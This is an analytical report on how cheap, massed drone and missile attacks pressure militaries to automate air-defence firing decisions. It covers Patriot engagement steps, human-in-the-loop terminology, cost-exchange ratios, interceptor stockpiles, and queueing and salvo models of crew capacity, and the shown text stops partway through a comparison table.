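# How cheap mass attacks push militaries to take people out of firing decisions

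## How air defence works and where people make the decisions

Air defence is the detection and destruction of hostile aircraft, missiles and drones before they reach their targets. A modern system has four main parts: radars that search the sky and track what they find, a command post whose computers process the radar data, launchers, and the interceptors (missiles, drones or projectiles) that destroy incoming weapons. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 such systems, cites an estimate that 89 countries operate air defences. The systems generally have one setting in which a person authorises each launch and another in which the system detects targets and fires on them by itself, within limits that people set beforehand.

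Armed forces take great care to settle who may fire, at what and on whose orders, and a stray air defence missile can kill a friendly pilot or airliner passengers. The usual explanation for why a military would still give up approval of each shot is that attackers force it to, by sending cheap weapons in greater numbers than a human crew can handle. Judging that explanation requires knowing what a crew does during an engagement and how much the machine already does for it.

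### One missile, from detection to assessment

Suppose a cruise missile is flying towards an air base that a Patriot battery defends. Patriot is a mobile American air defence system that the U.S. Army first fielded in 1984. In its field manual on air and missile defence, the U.S. Army (2020) divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess.

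The radar sweeps its sector and picks up an echo, which shows only that something is there. As more echoes arrive, the computer joins them into a track, the system's running record of one object in the air, with its position, speed and assigned identity. People have chosen which sector the radar searches, and they watch the screen, but the radar and computer detect and follow the object automatically.

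The track now needs two labels, and much of the trouble in air defence comes from confusing them. Classification means working out what the object is, such as a cruise missile or a particular model of fighter. Identification means working out whose it is, and a Patriot crew sees the result as friendly, hostile or unknown. A further check, discrimination, separates real weapons from decoys. The computer relies largely on how the object moves. According to Bode and Watts, the system calculates the object's trajectory and velocity and compares them with the zones in which it may fire, which planners draw up from the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft.

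Defenders also use IFF ("identification friend or foe") to identify aircraft. The defender sends a coded radio query, and equipment aboard a friendly aircraft should automatically answer with the right code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may have failed, the crew may have loaded the wrong code, or the aircraft may be an airliner with no military codes. A cruise missile has no equipment to answer with, so IFF cannot confirm that the track in this example is hostile. Once the computer has classified a track as an incoming missile, that track will almost always be treated as hostile. A friendly jet misclassified as a missile therefore loses most of its protection, as happened in Iraq in 2003.

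At this stage, the crew adds information from outside the radar. Hawley worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist, later at the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley writes that the radar detects and classifies objects, while people supply context, judge whether an object is a valid target and apply the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a unit may shoot. People do some of this by talking to one another. The U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Reference Handbook* (2000) describes separate voice circuits, one on which the officers in charge at battalion and battery discuss identity and another on which their assistants handle engagements.

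Meanwhile the system calculates where the missile is heading and when it will arrive, and pairs it with a launcher. The arrival time matters because an interception too close to the base does no good. The Army calls the minimum useful distance the keep-out range. The time budget is the number of seconds between detecting a weapon and the last moment when firing can still stop it outside that range. Every query, label and conversation described so far, as well as the decision to fire, has to fit within that budget.

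The person at the console may not be the one who makes that decision. The Army uses the term "kill chain" for the linked commanders who can authorise an engagement. Under its manual, commanders should delegate this authority to the lowest level possible, but in practice that level can be quite high. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot, so a crew with a clear picture of the target might have to wait for permission from someone elsewhere.

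Once the order to fire comes, the system automatically sends a launch command from the control station to the selected launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio. The radar picks up the interceptor as it climbs, and the computer steers it until its own seeker can find the target. Older Patriot missiles explode close to the target, while the newer PAC-3 type hits it directly. Before the explosion or impact, the crew have one last, very short chance to abort the interceptor in flight.

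The last step is to assess whether the shot worked and whether there is time for another. A shortage of time can remove this judgement even when a person fires every shot. A battery with enough time can fire once, check the result and fire again only if it must, which the Army calls shoot-look-shoot. If time is shorter, it may fire a salvo of two or more interceptors almost at once, without waiting to see whether one is enough. In a heavy attack, troops with weapons such as the Stinger, a small missile that guides itself after launch, fire at one target and turn to the next without checking whether they hit the first.

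### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe this sequence as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and they describe the human role by its position relative to the loop. Patriot has settings for two of the three positions. In semi-automatic mode the crew is in the loop, which means the battery fires at the cruise missile only if a person approves the shot. In automatic mode the crew is on the loop, which means the battery fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it.

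A person is out of the loop when the weapon selects a target and fires with nobody able to intervene in time. The Israeli Harpy drone is close to a pure example. Since the early 1990s, it has been able to search for enemy radars and destroy them without an operator. An air defence battery can end up in the same position without anyone choosing it. If the automatic mode fires faster than the crew can understand what is on the screen, the crew has the right to stop the shot but can't use it in time. Hawley goes further and regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

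Sources use the "loop" terms differently, which can mislead anyone who compares them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the United States, sorts weapons by who selects the target and does not use the "loop" terms.

| How the weapon behaves | Hawley | Bode and Watts | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer picks a target and waits for a person to approve the shot | In the loop | On the loop | Semi-autonomous |
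| The computer fires unless a person stops it | On the loop | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| The computer fires and nobody can intervene | Autonomous | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classifies systems differently again. It places the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects warships, and Israel's Iron Dome out of the loop, though it notes that people may be able to oversee both. It treats the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as a matter of degree.

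Bode and Watts group the first two rows of the table because, they argue, a required approval can become something like a brief chance to veto when a system runs at machine speed. The operator has only a few seconds to react to a target the computer has already chosen. This is a fair point about the quality of the judgement, since a person who approves whatever the screen proposes has checked very little. But the modes still differ in what happens if the crew freezes or cannot make sense of the picture. A semi-automatic battery holds its fire and may let a missile through (air defenders call such a missile a leaker), while an automatic battery shoots and may destroy a friendly aircraft. A commander's choice of mode depends a good deal on which of these errors the commander fears more.

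A military can automate some steps of the sequence and leave others to people. In the Second World War, US Navy gunners used a sight that automatically corrected for the target's movement, but they still followed the aircraft by hand and decided when to fire. Patriot has separate settings for identification and engagement, so a crew can identify tracks itself or leave that to the computer, whichever firing mode it uses. "A human in the loop" is therefore a weaker assurance than it sounds, because a person may approve every launch while relying entirely on a machine to identify the target as hostile.

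Weapons can often do much more on their own than policy allows. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company. Anduril has marketed the drones as having an operator on the loop. They can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still had to make the final call on each attack.

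The Pentagon's rule is looser than either label. Its directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard with no formal definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

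### Money and time

Cheap mass attacks put two kinds of pressure on the defender, which accounts of drone warfare often confuse. One is financial. The U.S. Army observed in 2000 that an adversary could buy a significant number of drones or cruise missiles for the price of one or two advanced aircraft, without paying to train pilots or run air bases. Stopping those weapons may cost more than building them. The usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. A ratio above one means the defender spends more than the attacker for each weapon stopped.

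The other pressure is on time and attention. An attacker can shorten the time budget by using a faster weapon. Even a single ballistic missile leaves little time for discussion. The attacker can also use saturation, which means sending more weapons at once than the defence can engage in the time available. The U.S. Army manual treats saturation as a traditional tactic that enemies will keep using. It also warns of attacks that mix ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones from several directions. These are even harder to stop, because a defence that concentrates on one threat or sector leaves itself open to the others.

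Financial pressure alone need not cause automation. If one cheap drone arrived every hour and the battery stopped each with an interceptor worth many times as much, the defender would lose money on every exchange and might eventually run out of missiles. But the crew would have most of an hour to study each track, ask other units about it and decide. Letting the computer fire by itself would not make the interceptor cheaper. Scarcity might even be an argument for more human deliberation, since each wasted shot matters more. The natural remedies are cheaper interceptors or leaving less important sites undefended, which the Army's planning already permits.

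If a dozen ballistic missiles arrive together, the crew doesn't have time to examine all twelve tracks, even if each missile costs as much as the interceptor fired at it (a cost-exchange ratio of one). The case for automatic fire is strong here. Hawley, who warned the Army for years against relying on Patriot's automatic mode, accepts it because people who insist on approving each shot in a saturation attack could be overwhelmed. American policy is based on the same reasoning. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts operator-supervised systems that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exempted systems must fire at objects rather than people, but the exemption sets no condition on the price of the attacking weapon.

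Attackers can afford to send cheap weapons in large numbers, and large numbers use up the crew's time. Lack of time also raises the defender's costs, because a crew that can't check the result of one shot before firing again uses more interceptors per target. But cheap weapons don't always leave crews short of time. The attacker may send only a few at a time, or the defender may answer a larger attack with more crews, or with radars that detect targets farther away and so give crews longer to respond.

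The argument that cheap mass attacks push people out of firing decisions is therefore a chain of separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Attackers can build many missiles and drones for less than defenders spend to stop them.
2. This lets attackers send more weapons at once than a crew can judge one by one.
3. Militaries in that position adopt modes in which the weapon fires unless a person stops it.
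4. The people who supervise those modes often fail to catch the machine's mistakes, and some of the mistakes destroy friendly or civilian aircraft.
5. Militaries can win back part of the lost control, but they give up some speed or protection to do so.
6. When one military automates its firing decisions, its rivals come under pressure to do the same.
7. Competition erodes human oversight in a similar way where companies and governments use AI outside weapons.

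## What an attack costs and what stopping it costs

One Patriot missile costs about a hundred times as much as a Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that explodes on its target. The actual cost-exchange ratio may be even higher, because interceptors sometimes miss and defenders often fire more than one at each drone.

### Working out the ratio

Suppose each interceptor has a probability p of destroying its target, and that one miss does not make another more likely. The chance that n interceptors all miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A defender who wants an overall probability P of stopping the weapon needs that chance to be no more than 1 − P, which gives

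n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. If each interceptor costs c and the attacking weapon costs a, the cost-exchange ratio is nc/a.

If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting a drone (p = 0.8) and the defender wants a 96% chance of stopping it (P = 0.96), the defender must fire two. Two Patriot interceptors at $4 million each cost $8 million, about 229 times the price of a $35,000 drone. Raising the chance of stopping the drone to 99% takes a third interceptor and brings the ratio to about 343. These figures may be too low, because a decoy or radar error that causes the first miss may well cause the next, and extra shots would then add less protection than calculated here.

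The price of the Patriot missile is fairly well established. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the current model, the PAC-3 MSE, at $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal. beSpacific's *Status of key US Munitions* reports that CSIS took its unit costs from American budget documents. The drone's price is only an estimate. *Counter-UAS*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, gives a range of $20,000 to $50,000 and adds that some analysts think the Russian-built version costs more. Across that range, two Patriots cost roughly 160 to 400 times as much as the drone.

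A crew with time for shoot-look-shoot needs the second missile only one time in five. It uses an average of 1.2 missiles, costing $4.8 million, to get the same 96% protection as firing both at once, and the cost ratio falls from 229 to 137.

Defenders have many weapons cheaper than Patriot. The table uses prices from the same article and from Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*, with the Patriot price rounded to $4 million.

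| Interceptor | Approximate price | Cost of one shot relative to a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,100 | 0.06 |
| AS3 Surveyor, an interceptor drone | $15,000 | 0.4 |
| APKWS, a laser-guided rocket | $35,000 | 1 |
| Coyote, a small jet-powered interceptor | $100,000–200,000 | 3–6 |
| Sidewinder, a short-range air-to-air missile | $500,000 | 14 |
| AMRAAM, a longer-range air-to-air missile | $1 million | 29 |
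| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $4 million | 114 |

### Nitze's test

American strategists argued about the same ratio in the 1980s, after President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, set out the thinking behind the American negotiating position in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). He said that missile defences had to be feasible, able to survive an attack, and "cost-effective at the margin" (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The last condition meant that overwhelming the defence had to cost the Soviets more than maintaining it cost the United States, according to a newspaper clipping from the period (Reagan Library, 2025).

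"At the margin" means the test compares the cost of the next addition on each side, not total costs. If the Soviets could add a warhead for $1 million and the United States needed $3 million of extra defence to stop it, the Soviets could offset each addition to the defence for a third of what it cost. The defence would then encourage them to build more missiles.

People disputed whether SDI, the proposed US missile shield, would cost less than the countermeasures against it. One Soviet source put the cost of effective countermeasures at 1 to 2 percent of the cost of the shield. *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, a 1985 Heritage Foundation paper, argued that most countermeasures would cost more than critics supposed, and concluded that the cost-exchange ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose the programme. Nobody had built the shield, so neither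 side could check its figures against actual costs.

Patriot fails Nitze's test badly against Shahed drones. But the test concerns what a government should buy next, and instead of buying more Patriots, a government worried about drones can buy interceptor drones that cost less than their targets. Ballistic missiles are a harder case because the cheap weapons in the table can't stop them.

### What recent wars used up

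The U.S. Navy defended ships in the Red Sea for about a year against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* estimates that the Navy used about 200 SM-2 and SM-6 missiles, long-range interceptors carried by warships. Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, counted 220 missiles from the same family and valued all the weapons used at more than $1 billion, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. American forces shot down roughly 480 drones by various means. No Houthi weapon hit a warship, though 18% of the attacks struck civilian ships. Navy doctrine called for two shots at each threat, as in the example above.

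The 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 involved far more expensive weapons. Iran fired about 500 ballistic missiles, and analysts have identified only 50 to 60 impacts. The United States fired more than 150 interceptors from THAAD, a land-based system for stopping ballistic missiles, and about 80 SM-3s, the naval equivalent. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) estimates that these and Israel's Arrow interceptors cost $2.7 billion to $4.7 billion. That is roughly $5 million to $9 million for each missile Iran fired, including those nobody tried to stop. The range is wide partly because an SM-3 costs from about $8 million to more than $28 million, depending on the model and order size.

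In 2026 the United States fought a 39-day air campaign against Iran, and after a ceasefire the fighting resumed in the summer. CSIS estimated that the United States used between 1,060 and 1,430 of its 2,330 pre-war modern Patriot missiles in the first 39 days, according to Small Wars Journal. By late July between 759 and 827 remained, and the stock of THAAD interceptors had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278, according to a later CSIS analysis reported by Stars and Stripes (2026). The real numbers are secret, but in August a U.S. defence official and a NATO official called the lack of advanced interceptors in Europe "beyond critical", according to PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026).

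Ukraine can now stop many drones for less than they cost to build, but it still runs out of interceptors for ballistic missiles. In October 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the country was receiving 12 Patriot missiles a month, about a quarter of the earlier rate. At two shots per target, a month's supply would stop about six missiles. In a large Russian attack on 14 October, nearly all the ballistic missiles got through because the launchers were empty, according to a defence source cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine faces another year of critical Patriot interceptor shortages* (2026).

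### Why interceptors run out before money does

"Magazine depth" is the number of interceptors air defenders can fire before they must reload or wait for new ones. It can be very low at a single site. Al Tanf, an American garrison in Syria, relied on a Coyote launcher that held two missiles. Neither was reliable enough alone, so the operator had to fire both at one drone, and reloading took about 45 minutes, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*, which draws on interviews with American personnel. If a second drone had arrived during that time, the launcher would have been empty, regardless of how much the missiles cost.

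The same interviews describe the night of 13 April 2024, when Iran launched a large mixed attack on Israel. Twelve American fighters took up positions along the drones' expected routes. Together they carried 88 missiles to face more than 200 drones. The jets ran out of missiles within 20 minutes, and fresh aircraft took over.

A country can also run short of interceptors. CSIS calculated that the United States had received 534 THAAD interceptors by mid-2025. Filling the launchers of its eight batteries takes 384, which leaves 150 for reloading and reserve. The United States used about that many in 12 days during the June war, and it had received no new ones since July 2023.

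Factories can't close such gaps quickly. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), the United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks, which would take three years to replace at the early 2026 production rate of about 600 a year. Russia builds an estimated 50,000 to 70,000 Shahed-type drones a year. If defenders fired two Patriots at each drone, a year's production of the missile would stop about as many drones as Russia builds in two days.

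Money is a much smaller obstacle, at least for the United States. At $3.9 million each, the Patriots that American forces fired in the first 39 days cost between $4.1 billion and $5.6 billion. *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* (Park) puts the administration's munitions request in its 2027 defence budget at $95 billion, so those Patriots cost about 4 to 6 percent of that amount. In July the Army awarded the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriot missiles through 2032 (Army Times, 2026). But the missiles in the 2027 request will not start to arrive until May 2029. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by Park and Mark Cancian, concludes that the problem is now time rather than money.

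Interceptor shortages may already affect decisions about war. The New York Times reported in July 2026 that President Donald Trump had set aside plans for a major escalation against Iran partly because the response could drain American interceptor stocks. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) relays this account but includes a caution from Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general, that outsiders can't know whether the shortage was decisive.

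### When a "losing" ratio is worth paying

Many air defenders think the cost-exchange ratio compares the wrong things. Peter Mitchell, a U.S. Army air defence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that the defender should compare the interceptor's price with the loss it prevents. Iran launched about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024. Mitchell writes that if a tenth had reached cities, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded in crowded areas. Likewise, a $4 million Patriot costs little compared with losing a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew.

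A small addition to the formula takes account of this. Let D be the expected damage from an attacking weapon that nobody intercepts, meaning the probability that it hits something multiplied by the value of what it would destroy. Firing n interceptors makes sense, compared with not firing at all, if

P × D > n × c

Whether an interception is worth its cost depends on the damage it is expected to prevent, regardless of the drone's price. Two Patriot missiles fired together cost $8 million and stop a drone 96% of the time, so firing them is worthwhile if the drone's expected damage exceeds about $8.3 million. A drone heading for an empty field is far below that threshold. A drone with a 10% chance of destroying a $100 million aircraft has an expected damage of $10 million, so it is worth shooting down even though the missiles cost 229 times as much as the drone.

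But firing both missiles at once would not be worth the money. The first prevents $8 million of expected damage for $4 million. The second matters only if the first misses, so it prevents just $1.6 million more for another $4 million. It would be worth firing only if the drone's expected damage exceeded $25 million. If the crew has time to see the first missile miss, a second shot would prevent $8 million of expected damage and be worth the $4 million.

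Scarcity complicates Mitchell's argument. A defender who can't replace a missile for three years loses more than its purchase price by firing it, because the missile won't be available for a later, more dangerous attack. If the last Patriot could prevent $40 million of damage tomorrow, $40 million is a better value for c than $4 million. By that measure, firing it at today's drone is a mistake. Mitchell notes that Israel made this kind of choice in October 2024, when it deliberately let through some of the less destructive missiles to save interceptors.

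A defender can also reduce the expected damage. In the same attack, 32 missiles got past the defences at Israel's Nevatim airbase, and one hit a hardened shelter for F-35 fighters. The missiles damaged only a handful of hangars and no aircraft. The Foreign Policy Research Institute concludes that shelters, spare runways and dispersed aircraft can keep a base working for less than interceptors cost. These measures also make it safer to let some missiles through.

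Mitchell also objects that the ratio leaves out attacks that never happen. Long-range air defences keep enemy bombers away and force the attacker to rely on more expensive weapons fired from a distance. This is plausible, but the benefit is hard to measure because an enemy may hold back for many reasons. The argument also supports owning Patriots more than firing them at drones, since a battery that has run out of missiles can't deter an attack. Mitchell accepts that using Patriots against $500 drones is unsustainable and wants cheaper weapons used instead.

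### How cheaper interceptors can mean less time

Cheap interceptors can make defense cost less than the attack, but they can also make the crew's work harder because they usually have a shorter range and are less likely to hit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a Sting interceptor drone succeeds 30% of the time. Defenders would need about nine for a 96% chance of stopping a Shahed. At $2,100 each, nine would cost $18,900, about half the price of the Shahed, but the crew would have to launch and steer up to nine interceptors instead of two.

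Shorter-range weapons also leave less time to engage each target. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 400 seconds to cross the last 20 kilometres to its target and 40 seconds to cross the last two. A gun or small interceptor with a two-kilometre range therefore gives its crew a tenth of the time that a 20-kilometre missile would. It also protects about a hundredth of the area, so covering the same region takes about a hundred times as many positions. Each position needs people to recognise targets and decide whether to fire, unless a computer does part of the work or one crew supervises several positions.

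The high price of a Patriot leads to automation indirectly. It pushes defenders towards cheaper weapons that need many more engagements, and they then run short of people instead of missiles. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that Ukraine does not have enough trained pilots for interceptor drones that fly at around 300 kilometres an hour, and that developers there are trying to automate the final approach.

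Cheap mass attacks don't always force militaries to take people out of firing decisions. A fighter armed with cheap, short-range APKWS rockets can fly out to meet the drones, so the defence isn't left to the last minute. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found that American crews in April 2024 used maps and infrared cameras to make sure their targets weren't cars. Because the drones were slow, the crews could let some pass, fall back towards the area they were defending, and attack again.

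Scarce and expensive interceptors can instead make crews deliberate more before firing. A crew down to its last few Patriots has a strong reason to check whether the target is real, where it is heading and whether one shot will be enough, whereas a crew with plenty of $2,100 drones loses little by firing at a doubtful target, provided it is not a friendly aircraft. Army Times reports that CSIS expects low stocks to make American forces save interceptors or reserve them for the most dangerous threats. Pettyjohn similarly suggests that the Navy may have to accept more risk in its rule of two shots per threat.

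## How many attackers a crew can handle at once

A crew can check each target less carefully when it has less time or when more targets arrive in that time. Dividing a target's distance by its speed gives a rough estimate of the time available.

### From distance to seconds

For a missile that skims the sea, the curve of the Earth limits how far away a ship's radar can see it. A common approximation is

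d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is the distance in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water first sees a missile flying at 3 metres when it is about 25 km away. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 83 seconds later. At 850 metres per second it arrives in 29.

The crew can't use all of that time. The interceptor has to meet the missile outside the keep-out range, k, and needs time to fly there. If the missile flies at speed v and the interceptor at an average speed u, the time budget is

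T = (d − k)/v − k/u

Suppose the keep-out range is 3 km, the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and the machines need 10 seconds to form a track and launch. The time budget against the slower missile is then 70 seconds, which leaves people 60 seconds to decide. Against the faster missile it is 23 seconds, which leaves them 13. The faster missile flies less than three times as fast but leaves people less than a quarter of the time to decide, because the machines need 10 seconds in both cases.

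| Weapon first seen at 25 km | Speed | Time to arrival | Time left for people | Targets one person can judge at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 50 m/s | 500 s | 427 s | 42 |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 83 s | 60 s | 6 |
| Supersonic missile | 850 m/s | 29 s | 13 s | 1 |

*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001), a paper by engineers who design ship defences for the U.S. Navy, describes a missile that appears 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away and hits the ship 20 seconds later. A manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, which leaves five for everything else, including the interceptor's flight. The engineers conclude that the Navy can't have a person approve the shot in this case.

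In the Red Sea, Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason could see Houthi ballistic missiles one to two minutes before they arrived, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. He had 9 to 15 seconds of that time to decide what to do.

Short-range ballistic missiles aimed at targets on land can take several minutes to arrive. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, gives flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. It allows 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 for the Patriot crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor. If the interceptor itself needs 20 seconds, a three-minute flight leaves the crew about two minutes to verify and identify targets, which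 is enough for 12 missiles at 10 seconds each but only two at a minute each.

### A queue with a deadline

Suppose ten subsonic missiles appear together and one officer must approve every shot. With 60 usable seconds and 10 seconds per decision, the officer can approve shots at only six. The other four get through, even if the ship has plenty of interceptors and none misses.

Cutting each decision to 2 seconds would let the officer approve 30 shots, but the ship may be unable to fire that many. Some interceptors home in on radar energy reflected from the target, so the ship has to keep a guidance radar pointed at the target during the last part of the flight. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) lists three or four such radars on warships with Aegis, the U.S. Navy's main air defence system. The table shows how many targets each part of an imaginary defence could handle,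 with all values assumed.

| Part of the defence | Assumed capacity | Targets in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, deciding slowly | 10 seconds per target | 6 |
| One officer, deciding quickly | 2 seconds per target | 30 |
| Three guidance radars | 15 seconds per target | 12 |
| 16 ready interceptors | Two per target | 8 |

The part of the defense with the lowest capacity limits how many missiles a crew can stop. If the officer decides five times faster, the crew stops eight of the ten missiles instead of six, and then runs out of interceptors. The other two would get through even if the decision were fully automatic.

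Navy analysts use a more detailed version of this calculation. *A Ship Defense Analysis Process* (Farris and Stuckey, 2000) describes a simulation that represents weapon control as a series of delays and queues, including the time to assign a weapon, launch it, guide it to the target and assess the result.

Missiles that arrive at irregular intervals cause another problem, because several may come close together even if the average rate is manageable. Ma, Wu and Liu (2022), in *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory*, treat missiles as customers who keep flying towards the target while they wait. If λ missiles arrive per second on average and one server can deal with μ per second, the chance that a missile waits longer than W seconds is

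(λ/μ) × e^(−(μ − λ)W)

If an officer averages 10 seconds per decision and must start on each missile within 60 seconds, the chance of starting too late on any given missile is 2.5% when missiles arrive every 20 seconds on average. The chance rises to 24% when they arrive every 12.5 seconds, even though the officer can still keep up on average. These figures are too high because the formula keeps missiles in the queue after they have hit the ship, but the risk does climb steeply as the officer runs out of spare time.

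Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated attack on four ships. Each ship could fire at seven missiles at once and needed an average of 60 seconds for each, so a ship working alone could keep up with at most one missile every 8.6 seconds. As the launch rate increased, the share of missiles that got through barely changed at first, then rose sharply past a critical point. The researchers also note that attackers can raise their launch rate far more easily than they can build faster missiles.

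### Hughes's salvo model

Wayne Hughes, a U.S. Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, devised a simple model of missile battles between ships. Wills (2022) calls it a standard way of understanding cruise missile combat. In words, losses equal the attacking missiles minus the missiles stopped, divided by the hits needed to disable a ship. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, writes this as

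ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

Here A is the number of attacking ships, and each fires α well-aimed missiles. B is the number of defending ships. Each can stop b₃ missiles, and b₁ hits disable it. ΔB, the number of defending ships disabled, can't fall below zero or rise above B.

If two defending ships can each stop ten missiles, and two hits disable a ship, an attack with 20 missiles does no damage. With 22 missiles, two get through and disable one ship. With 24, four get through and disable both. Every missile beyond the ships' combined capacity gets through, so a 20% larger attack is enough to go from no damage to the loss of both ships.

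A small delay can have the same effect as a larger attack. If two ships can each stop one missile every six seconds for a minute, a crew that hesitates for six seconds at the start stops nine instead of ten. If both crews hesitate that long against 20 missiles, two get through and one ship is lost. If they hesitate for 12 seconds, both ships are lost. Hughes accounts for poor readiness by multiplying the defence by a number between 0 and 1, and both ships would also be lost here if that number were 0.8.

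Real defences do not have such a sharp threshold, because interceptors miss. Prengaman and colleagues calculate the chance of stopping every missile in an attack as Pᴺ, where P is the chance of stopping each missile and N is the number of missiles. If two interceptors give a 96% chance of stopping each missile, as in the earlier example, the chance of stopping all ten is only 66%, even if the crew has time to engage every one. A third interceptor per missile raises that chance to 92%, so extra time to fire helps even a crew that can already engage every missile.

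Hughes did not expect the model to predict battles. One student, Thomas Beall, tested simple equations of this kind against 14 battles from the two world wars. They fitted reasonably well when Beall supplied facts from the battle, such as which ships fired and how often they hit, but were no use for forecasting without them. Another student, Jeffrey Cares, compared the salvo model with 275 battles in a computerised Navy wargame. The results differed mainly because ships fired at the same targets as one another or used more missiles than they needed. The model is better for showing that a threshold exists than for locating it for a particular fleet.

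### Approving, vetoing and approving in groups

Some of the work a crew does on each target takes time but little judgement. Aegis computers combine the radar data and calculate when to fire and where the interceptor will meet the target, while operators select the weapon (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). Automating such calculations saves time and leaves the firing decision to a person. If that doesn't save enough time, a military can change what it asks the person to do.

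If a crew approves each shot and takes 10 seconds to check a target, it needs 100 seconds for ten targets. If it has only 60 seconds, it can check six targets properly and let four through, or spend 6 seconds on each of the ten and check them less thoroughly.

If the crew only has a veto, the weapon fires unless they stop it. Suppose it fires at a new target every 2 seconds and so engages all ten within 20 seconds. A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to judge a track can check at most two before the weapon fires at them. This may be enough if nine tracks are obviously missiles and one looks odd, because the supervisor can spend the whole time on the odd one once someone has noticed it. A programmed pause before firing would help, but it would use up some of the time available to engage the attackers.

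Bertuccelli suggests that crews might accept less checking because failing to fire at a missile with a chemical or nuclear warhead could cost thousands of lives, while shooting down a friendly military aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. The case for automatic fire is much weaker if the warhead is conventional or the aircraft might be an airliner.

A crew can also approve a group of targets at once. If ten tracks approach from the sea on the same course at the same speed, the crew may need only 20 seconds to judge all of them. Their shared course is good evidence that they belong together, but the crew could also approve firing on a friendly jet returning along that route with the missiles.

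Navies often approve groups of targets before an attack begins. Ousborne recommended in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* that operators manage weapons through rules set in advance instead of reacting to each threat in real time. Officers can write these rules, which the Navy calls "doctrine", without time pressure, and the computer then applies them to every track that fits them.

Prengaman and colleagues give a sample rule for the Ship Self-Defense System, which the Navy developed for aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. It allows the ship to launch two missiles automatically at an airborne object that

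- has an identity of "unknown"
- is flying at 500 knots (926 km/h) or more
- has failed one coded military IFF check
- appears on radar as a track of high enough quality.

The rule for the ship's gun doesn't require a failed IFF check. Operators apply such rules to particular sectors around the ship and can add limits on altitude or on how close the object's path will come to it. Even so, a friendly fighter with a broken IFF set could meet every condition in the sample. The officers would have approved the rule based on a description of a target, without examining the aircraft.

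The engineers partly make up for this by demanding better evidence. They allow the system to recommend firing at a false track once in x hours, where x is secret, but in normal automatic operation it may launch a missile at one only once in 100x hours. For quick-reaction automatic fire, however, they accept the same error rate as for recommendations. These limits mainly concern tracks that match no real object, such as those caused by echoes from the sea. A friendly aircraft produces a valid track, so the ship needs separate safeguards to identify it.

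The table compares these four kinds of control for ten missiles and 60 usable seconds, using the same assumed values.

| Control | Time the crew needs before firing | What the crew checks | If the crew does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
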